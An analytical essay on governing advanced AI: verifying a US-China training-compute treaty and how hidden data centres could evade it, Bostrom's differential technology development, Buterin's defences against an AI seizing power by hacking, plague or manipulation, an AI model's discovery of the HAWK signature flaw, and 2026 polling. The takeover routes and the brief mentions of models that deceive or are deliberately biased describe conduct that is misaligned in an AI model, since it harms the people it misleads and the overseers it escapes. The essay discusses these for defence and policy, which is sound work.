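Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^24 operations (the basic calculations a chip performs). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets this limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers a halt the only acceptable response to the risk. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations in early 2025.

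If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak at a common precision, a run of 10^24 operations takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. The difficulty of most later steps depends on this number.

Each government begins by declaring its AI chips. Under the draft agreement, any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) has to be in a monitored facility. Writing the declaration is easy, but China would have to admit to having smuggled chips, and both countries would have to decide what to disclose about military chips.

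Inspectors then confirm the count and compare it with production records. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies supply the specialised memory, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Older chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

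To confirm a site's workload, inspectors add up its chip-hours, subtract those whose use they have verified, and check that too few remain for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 operations would use just under 10% of them. If the run were spread over a year, it would use less than 1% of that year's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's activity, or even more if several sites could share the work. Devices that might make this precision possible are still at the pilot stage. Until they are ready, inspectors could stay on site and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. This would be reliable but expensive, because the owners would have paid for chips that sat idle.

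The hardest step is finding undeclared sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of detection with how long a site of each size would take to reach two possible limits at the speed assumed above.

| Number of H100s | Power | Appearance from above if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Distinctive | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
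| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly distinctive | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 790 years |

With a limit of 10^24, a site of 1,000 chips could break the agreement in a month, and satellites would probably not identify it. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. Only very large sites could exceed that within about a year, and those are much harder to hide. But a higher limit would let both countries train much more powerful models, which might already be dangerous. Negotiators therefore have to consider how easily a limit can be checked as well as how much risk they will accept.

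Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that underwater sites with 100,000 chips are technically feasible but harder to build unnoticed than other kinds of sites. Satellites and supply-chain records would be most useful during construction.

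There are some reasons for hope. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. A large site also needs builders, engineers and electricity suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. And if inspectors reliably track all new chips, they only have to find the existing stock once.

When a check fails, governments have to decide how to respond, and the cause may be cheating, a software error or a faulty device. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on stages of further disclosure that end in a clear finding. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a project as possible responses. But their treaty's governing council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each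 would help judge its own violations. The response could also come too late, since 10,000 chips could finish a run in three days.

Finding hidden sites is still the weakest step, because governments cannot respond to a data centre they do not know about. They do have experience with sanctions and disputed evidence, although these sometimes go badly.

### Better algorithms and distributed training

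Limiting computation is an indirect way to limit what models can do, and a fixed limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer that once needed 10,000 chips could get the same result in the same time with about 370. Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but then they would have to monitor more owners and smaller sites.

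Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check compliance. This is likely to be harder than checking chips, because a few researchers with a new idea leave fewer traces than a data centre.

Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on the same model, could make secret training harder to detect. If it works well, ten sites with 1,000 chips each can replace one with 10,000, and the smaller sites are harder to recognise. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so this does not yet show that a secret network could compete with the leading developers.

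*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that distributed training will work with little loss, but they still think verification is possible, though only if it covers small data centres too. Neither approach works for chips that have already disappeared, which is a reason to start tracking before any agreement exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) looks for measures that could be in place within about a year under existing legal powers.

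### Secrecy, surveillance and state power

Companies fear that inspectors would take their trade secrets, and governments have the same fear about military secrets. Hashes and confidential computing can address this by letting a verifier confirm that a calculation followed the rules without seeing the calculation. For the most sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Nobody has built one yet, so for now deeper checks on military systems would require more trust than the rivals have in each other.

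Another objection is that verification would let governments monitor ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues reply that their proposal would cover only projects using thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt nearly all businesses and researchers. This is a weaker defense of the draft treaty, whose 16-chip limit would affect many universities and small companies. The objection will become stronger as algorithms improve and limits fall.

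The most serious concern is that governments could misuse these tools. A government that can switch off chips remotely could use this against a political opponent or a foreign country, and Ansari expects many states to refuse to depend on such a switch. A system that detects banned uses of AI could also enforce censorship if a government added criticism of itself to the banned uses. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates more.

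One safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Ansari found no prototype of a comparable system for authorising training runs, and anyone designing one would still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens if one government does not respond. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement. Separating verification from enforcement would make the tools less dangerous if the wrong people gained control of them, but governments that discovered a violation would have to stop it by other means.

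## Why the order in which technologies arrive matters

If current estimates are right, tamper-resistant meters inside AI chips will arrive years too late for the first superhuman AI researchers, however well the meters work. People who cannot prevent a dangerous technology may therefore still gain a lot by changing which technologies arrive before it.

### Bostrom's case for choosing an order

Bostrom's reply to people who think steering technology is futile starts from the premise that every important capability will eventually appear if research continues, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it. Or it might depend on a technology that nobody happens to develop, although research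 continues elsewhere.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine the order in which technologies arrive. Two worlds might both end up with engineered viruses and vaccines that can stop them, but the vaccines might come first in only one.

The order in which technologies arrive may also be easier to control than which ones are eventually developed. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), pointed out that bans tend to be violated, especially when a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still achieves most of its purpose if some people violate it, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could be fatal. Bostrom wanted defences to be ready before many independent groups could attack. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors quickly while delaying biological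 weapons as long as possible.

Speeding up everything by the same factor would achieve nothing because, as Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence*, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. His principle of differential technology development is therefore about the relative speeds at which technologies develop.

Bostrom's main example compares superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things with atomic precision. A safe superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from superintelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the other danger, so the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total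 risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

This argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra time let researchers halve its risk to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, which is slightly better than 20%. Bostrom expects the risk from superintelligence to fall considerably over several decades, mainly because researchers would learn more about controlling such systems.

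### The risk of waiting

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks to compare the risks of hurrying and waiting. A state risk comes from being in a situation, so it adds up the longer the situation lasts. The longer a soldier looks over a parapet, the more likely he is to be shot. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks for the world. A step risk comes from making a transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend mostly on how well people had prepared.

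If the state risk were 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would improve the chances of survival if people used it to cut the step risk by more than that. In 2014 Bostrom considered the state risk low enough that a ten-year delay would add little risk.

Kenzi Amodei questioned this in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from a reading group on the book. Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations among an enormous number of stars, so something may stop nearly all civilisations from spreading. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers could still spread visibly through space, so some other danger, possibly one that comes before AI, would better explain the lack of signs. The argument is speculative, because the obstacle may instead lie far in the past, for example in the origin of life.

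A more practical reason for impatience is that people alive today will die while they wait, some from diseases that advanced AI might cure. Bostrom argues for delay on the assumption that future generations matter as much as the present one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably accept a larger step risk to get the benefits sooner.

The state risk has also changed since 2014, because criminals can now download capable AI models. A pause in frontier development would stop new dangers from appearing but leave hospitals and power grids exposed to existing ones, so its value depends on how quickly people repair their defences during it. The AI Futures Project wants a long pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

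### Three routes to the most powerful systems

By the time the most powerful AI arrives, weaker AI may already have changed who holds power and what tools they have. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three ways this could happen:

- In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on larger and larger tasks in many industries. Some people become extremely rich and many lose their jobs, all before an intelligence explosion begins.
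- If better collective reasoning comes first, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. More independent AI systems join this infrastructure later.

The table shows what each route would probably leave in place for the arrival of the most powerful systems.

| | Silent intelligence explosion | Turbocharged economy | Better collective reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
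| Institutions | Much like today's | Governments struggle to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power | Large groups may be able to deliberate and coordinate |
| Tools | Few new ones | Many new technologies, and experience with AI agents about as capable as people | Much better forecasts and strategic advice |
| Attitudes | Probably much like today's | AI is a major political issue, but perhaps because of jobs | People rely on AI to tell them what to trust, wisely or not |
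| Preparations that pay off | Automating safety research, planning a coordinated slowdown | Rules for AI agents, keeping power balanced and governments legitimate | Plans for ambitious cooperation, ways to measure which tools deserve trust |

For example, a law might set out who pays when an AI agent makes a costly mistake. In a turbocharged economy, courts could apply it to thousands of cases and legislators could correct it before anything more dangerous arrived, whereas courts might never apply it in a silent explosion. Forethought suggests that people in that scenario could leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help with them, which works only if that AI is safe.

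Forethought thinks it is a mistake to plan mainly for the silent route, as many people who worry about AI do. Technologies rarely improve in huge leaps, so AI well short of superintelligence should be able to change a great deal first. Forethought also considers the silent route unusually dangerous, and would try to avoid it by speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence but would help people deal with it.

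The events of 2026 fit none of the three routes neatly. AI is already the subject of bills, lawsuits and prime ministers' speeches, so an intelligence explosion would hardly be silent. But if it begins in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest it might, most governments, courts and hospitals will be much as they are now. People would then be alarmed, as in the second route, but their institutions would be those of the first. In that case, automating safety research and planning a slowdown are the most urgent preparations. If AGI arrives around 2050 instead, the other two routes become much more plausible, and there will be decades to test rules for AI agents.

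### Defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version of differential technology development called "d/acc", short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up technologies that protect against disease, hacking, physical attack and misinformation. Unlike Bostrom, he adds the condition that these defences should not require giving more power to a central authority. The authority may itself cause the danger, and people who feel defenceless may accept a protector who never gives up power.

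Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two earlier outbreaks. Scientists publish the new virus's genetic sequence, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make will follow within weeks. Meanwhile, ventilation and air filters slow the spread without anybody having to do anything. If each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halve that to 1.5, people only have to reduce it by a further third to stop the outbreak from growing. In Buterin's story, 60% of people achieve this by wearing a mask when their tester beeps and staying at home when they are infected.

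The same defences would make it harder for AI to seize power. Buterin expects that an AI trying to do so would hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, so he wants to make each of these difficult in advance. This approach does not require anyone to know whether a particular AI is trustworthy, and air filters would be useful even if no AI ever attacked.

They would also take a long time to install in most of the world's buildings. Buterin found this the most convincing kind of objection to his original proposal, because critics thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He proposes two ways to gain time. One is legal liability for harm, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. A hospital could be liable if an AI hijacked its computers and used them in a catastrophic attack on a power grid. That seems harsh, but often only the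 hospital can install security fixes on those computers.

If liability is not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. But companies would first have to design and install such chips, which could take most of a decade.

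Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Criminals may not have to wait that long, since the best downloadable models are only about half a year behind the leading models in cybersecurity, and anyone can rent the chips to run them.

### The flaw in HAWK

In the summer of 2026, an AI model helped researchers find a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, before anyone depended on it. Digital signatures let a phone check that a software update really comes from its manufacturer. Large quantum computers, if somebody builds them, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for more schemes that would withstand them. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

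Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Specialists already knew that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would allow a faster attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find that symmetry efficiently. One AI agent working on the problem dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

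For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had provided as a challenge, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack. But restoring their intended security would have required doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. No bank or phone manufacturer had to replace anything. If HAWK had been in use for five years, companies would have had to update many devices while attackers could read how to break them.

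In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time. The world is replacing its old public-key cryptography, so AI can test the candidate replacements before people rely on them. Green also notes that the attack he discusses used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Other young schemes may well have similar flaws.

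Much of the credit for finding the flaw in HAWK before it was adopted belongs to NIST, whose public competition exists to expose such flaws in time. Candidates have also failed late without AI, as when SIKE, from an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the HAWK finding as both promising and a challenge for lasting security. AI strengthened an existing review process, but the result also depended on who had the model. An intelligence agency with a similar model could have kept the flaw secret and waited for the world to adopt HAWK.

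The time humans need to check results may soon limit how much this kind of review can do. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anybody could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but nobody can run that attack in practice. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

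### Tools for judgement and coordination

Air filters and stronger cryptography protect people from particular attacks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also want AI that helps people notice dangers and agree on how to respond. For example, a forecasting system with a long public record of accuracy might lead two rival governments to accept the same estimate of a risk, though they could still disagree about what to do.

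A negotiation tool could help with the race between developers. Suppose two companies each privately tell an AI system how long a delay they would accept and what they would want in return. The system searches for an agreement that both prefer to racing and reveals nothing except that agreement. If there isn't one, neither company has exposed a weakness to its rival. The companies would have to trust the system and would still need a way to verify that both kept the agreement.

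*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) describes more of these tools. Several would help people work out what to believe, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains how they might look to a reader. Misleading material anywhere on the internet would appear with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Software would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. Another tool would show how accurate a person's or company's earlier statements on a subject had proved. A minister who read a developer's assurance that its new model was safe could immediately see whether its previous assurances had been correct.

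Forethought calls these proposals early sketches and expects the real products to look different, so they are not evidence that the tools would work. The AI models inside the tools may also be untrustworthy. A biased model built into every browser could mislead nearly everyone in the same direction, whereas a biased human fact-checker misleads only some readers. Someone might even have biased the model on purpose. Forethought hopes that tests of models' honesty will help, and accepts that some applications may have to wait until models are more trustworthy.

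Coordination tools could also do harm when they work well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group could use them to take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments are particularly risky. A system that lets two countries bind themselves to a treaty might also let one of them commit to attacking unless it gets what it wants.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to make useful tools arrive sooner. Researchers could collect examples of good and bad decisions for training, or write tests that developers can use to check whether a negotiation tool is improving. AI companies could reserve computing power for such work. Even a small gain might matter. If a negotiation tool would normally be ready in 14 months and a dangerous capability in 12, bringing the tool forward by three months would make it arrive first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would like around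 30% of the people working on existential risk to focus on this now, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation.

Better reasoning would help more with problems that depend on insight than with those that depend on experience. Bostrom made this point about enhancing human intelligence, and it seems to apply equally to AI advisers. Designing a safe AI system depends largely on insight, so cleverer researchers could get more done in the same time. Learning to live peacefully with a rival depends more on experience, which people don't gain any faster by being cleverer.

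### Can anyone change the order?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect outside help to speed up a tool's arrival most when the tool has few customers or its benefits go to everybody. For products with obvious commercial value, they largely accept the objection that extra effort achieves little because companies will build them as soon as they become possible. They think outside help might gain only weeks or months in those cases. A fact-checker for journalists may find a market by itself, but hardly any company will make much money selling a tool for negotiations between Washington and Beijing. According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), cheaper AI may later make today's work trivial to repeat. The work would still have been worthwhile if the tool was ready at a critical moment.

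Many technologies serve both attack and defence. Bostrom treated an advance as neutral for security if it helps both equally, unless it comes from a responsible country. An air filter is almost purely defensive, but a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers, so controlling who gets it first matters more than accelerating the research.

Poor prediction is a more serious problem, as Bostrom's own work shows. In 2002 he wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would reduce other risks, and he saw a strong initial case for advancing information technology as vigorously as possible. By 2014 he thought that a later superintelligence would probably be safer and, tentatively, that faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable. He applied the same principle both times, but he had changed his view of which technologies were dangerous and when.

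Bostrom argued in 2009 that predictability is a matter of degree. He never claimed that anyone could predict the whole sequence of technologies, but he argued that even people who rely on adapting quickly have to predict which present trends will last. Forethought adds that the next few changes are easier to foresee than later ones. That favours projects that bring benefits within a year or two, and ones useful in many possible futures, such as good training data or better ventilation.

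People who correctly predict which technology would be safest can still end up with a more dangerous one, because developing one technology tends to bring about another in cases of what Bostrom calls technology coupling. His example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. Even if emulation would be safer than ordinary AI, researchers who pursued it would learn a lot about how brains work, and somebody could use that knowledge to build a crude brain-like AI long before a faithful copy was possible. If this brain-like AI were more dangerous than both emulation and ordinary AI, pursuing emulation would have led to a worse result than developing ordinary AI.

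The most important coupling today is probably between automating safety research and automating AI research in general. Both need AI that can write code, design experiments and interpret the results. Forethought thinks a negotiation tool would have very little effect on the overall speed of AI, but it acknowledges that automated research in one area could spill over into others. Coupling is therefore strongest for automated safety research, the tool people would most need in a silent intelligence explosion. One way to limit the problem is to focus on work specific to safety, such as tests of whether a model is deceiving its users, and leave general research skills to the companies already improving them.

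Slowing dangerous technologies avoids this problem, but it is usually harder. Forethought points out that anyone can start building a useful tool, whereas a delay works only if nearly everybody takes part. A delay can also have side effects. Bostrom warned that an intelligence explosion will probably be faster if hardware is far ahead of software when it begins. If factories kept making AI chips during a two-year pause in training, developers might have far more computing power when they resumed.

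There is even an argument for starting dangerous research early. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) sets it out, following Bostrom, who reported it without endorsing it. The argument is that society will not prepare seriously for a technology until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because the supporting technologies are less advanced, so society will have more time to prepare. ChatGPT's effect on the AI Act partly supports the claim that serious preparation waits for a large research effort. But an early start also attracts money and talent, which bring the technology closer, and the extra time helps only if people use it.

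People have sometimes deliberately put defence first. The largest case is the replacement of today's public-key cryptography. Governments and companies have spent nearly a decade on standards that can resist quantum computers, although nobody has yet built one able to break the current standards. It is still uncertain whether they will finish in time. On a smaller scale, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while its researchers used the model to look for flaws, so some defenders had its abilities before most attackers did.

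Unlike tools for better judgement, both efforts had a specific threat to prepare for and an obvious group of people to do the work. Nobody has yet shown that developing such a tool faster changed how people handled a dangerous technology. Several projects from a 2025 fellowship on these tools are continuing, some with further support.

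## What the public thinks about AI

Tracking chips, holding back a release and paying for negotiation tools all need governments to act, and elected governments take some account of what voters want. In the United States, where most frontier developers are, a clear majority think AI is moving too fast, but they agree much less about what the danger is.

### American surveys in 2026

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error for the full sample is 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly (76% compared with 54%).

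According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job.

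More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent of respondents chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is close to the pause that Amodei considers infeasible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also found earlier that month that most Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

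Support for safety remained high when Quinnipiac's questions mentioned trade-offs. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. International cooperation divides people far more. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. A president negotiating a training limit with China would start with a much more divided public than one proposing safety standards at home.

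### What people are worried about

Job loss is the most widespread worry about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years. Fewer people worry about losing their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults (±3.3 points), 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but 30% feared it would make their own job obsolete, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

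In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. These worries can lead people to support different policies. Someone who fears misuse might mainly want limits on open-weight models, which criminals can download, but someone who fears uncontrolled agents has as much reason to worry about models that stay on their developers' servers.

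Most people also distrust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Some of those leaders are now asking for a slowdown, so voters can easily support a slowdown while distrusting the people proposing it.

Opposition to data centres is partly separate from opinion about AI. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These concerns apply to data centres whether or not they run AI. Opposition can also rise sharply without a matching rise in demand for AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in a survey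 ending in March to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July (±3.5 points). Over the same months, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, from 65% to 68%.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of the parents surveyed worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship.

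Many people who are worried about AI overall still expect it to help with some things. The Next Web (2026) reports Pew findings that 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 24% expected this for education. For how people do their jobs, 23% of Americans expected a positive effect, compared with 73% of AI experts. Support also depends on how much authority AI would have. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision.

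### How opinion has changed since 2022

Pollsters word their questions differently, so only repeated questions can show a trend. The table includes Pew's question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. It also includes two questions from a Gallup and Bentley University series that began in 2023, as reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

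| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew) | The same, ages 18–29 (Pew) | AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | AI will reduce US jobs within ten years, all adults (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 30% | 75% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 27% | 75% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 36% | 73% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 79% |

The share of all adults who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI rose almost entirely in the year after ChatGPT's release. It has since stayed within two points, even though AI has improved greatly. Young adults are the exception, because they were the least concerned group in 2022 and a majority are now more concerned than excited.

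Gallup's figures for all adults show a different trend. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The apparent trend depends on which years are compared, because the share rose eight points from 2025 to 2026 but was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023.

Pew's latest survey ended before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, but Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, little changed from March. This is some evidence that the incidents and the executives' warnings did not greatly change general attitudes to AI, though a question about daily life might easily miss a growing fear of catastrophe.

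### Other countries, including China

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew published surveys of 37 countries each, within a week of each other. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 countries. By contrast, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality. These findings are compatible, because a person may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to put people out of work. In both surveys, people in richer countries tended to be more pessimistic. Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries, and the expectation of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026).

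The polling company Ipsos has repeatedly asked people in about 30 countries, including China, whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that agreement rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Differences between countries are much larger than these changes. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 39% in the United States, according to the index's 2025 edition.

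That 44-point gap is an imprecise measure of the difference in enthusiasm. Ipsos surveys people online and says its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. People in different cultures also use answer scales differently, and many have heard little about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya, according to IT-Online.

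Surveys in China are also hard to interpret because the government promotes AI as a national project, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise it. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured this effect on a more sensitive subject, support for the Communist Party. About 90% of people expressed support when asked directly, but estimated support fell to between 50% and 70% when people reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, without revealing which. People probably feel freer to complain about AI than about the Party, so the distortion should be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

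Comparing one country's results over time is safer than comparing countries, since a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. Chinese opinion of AI products therefore probably became somewhat more favourable between 2022 and 2025. We can be less certain how much more favourable it is than American opinion, and we can infer little from it about what Chinese people would think of a treaty.

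Many people doubt that the United States and China, which would both have to sign an international agreement on AI, can regulate the technology effectively. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 37% of people across 25 countries trusted the United States to do so and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the EU.

### How firm these views are

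Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys that asked different questions about AI, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The general direction of American opinion is well established, but the size of the gap depends much more on the wording. Many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. In June, 37% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, and 52% told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

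A "not sure" option can have a similar effect. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found in September. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16% chose "not sure". Almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the figure was 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC. These two surveys are not enough to conclude that opinion stayed the same between February and September, or that it softened.

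The polls differ more on data centres. Around March 2026, Annenberg found 49% opposed to new ones in their area, and Quinnipiac found 65% opposed in their community. Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults that month and found about seven in ten opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% in favour, according to The Washington Times (2026). Sampling error of three or four points cannot explain a gap of more than 20. Almost everyone in Gallup's survey gave an opinion, whereas Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) includes people who are unsure in its percentages. Part of the gap may therefore come from people who lean towards opposition only when they have to choose.

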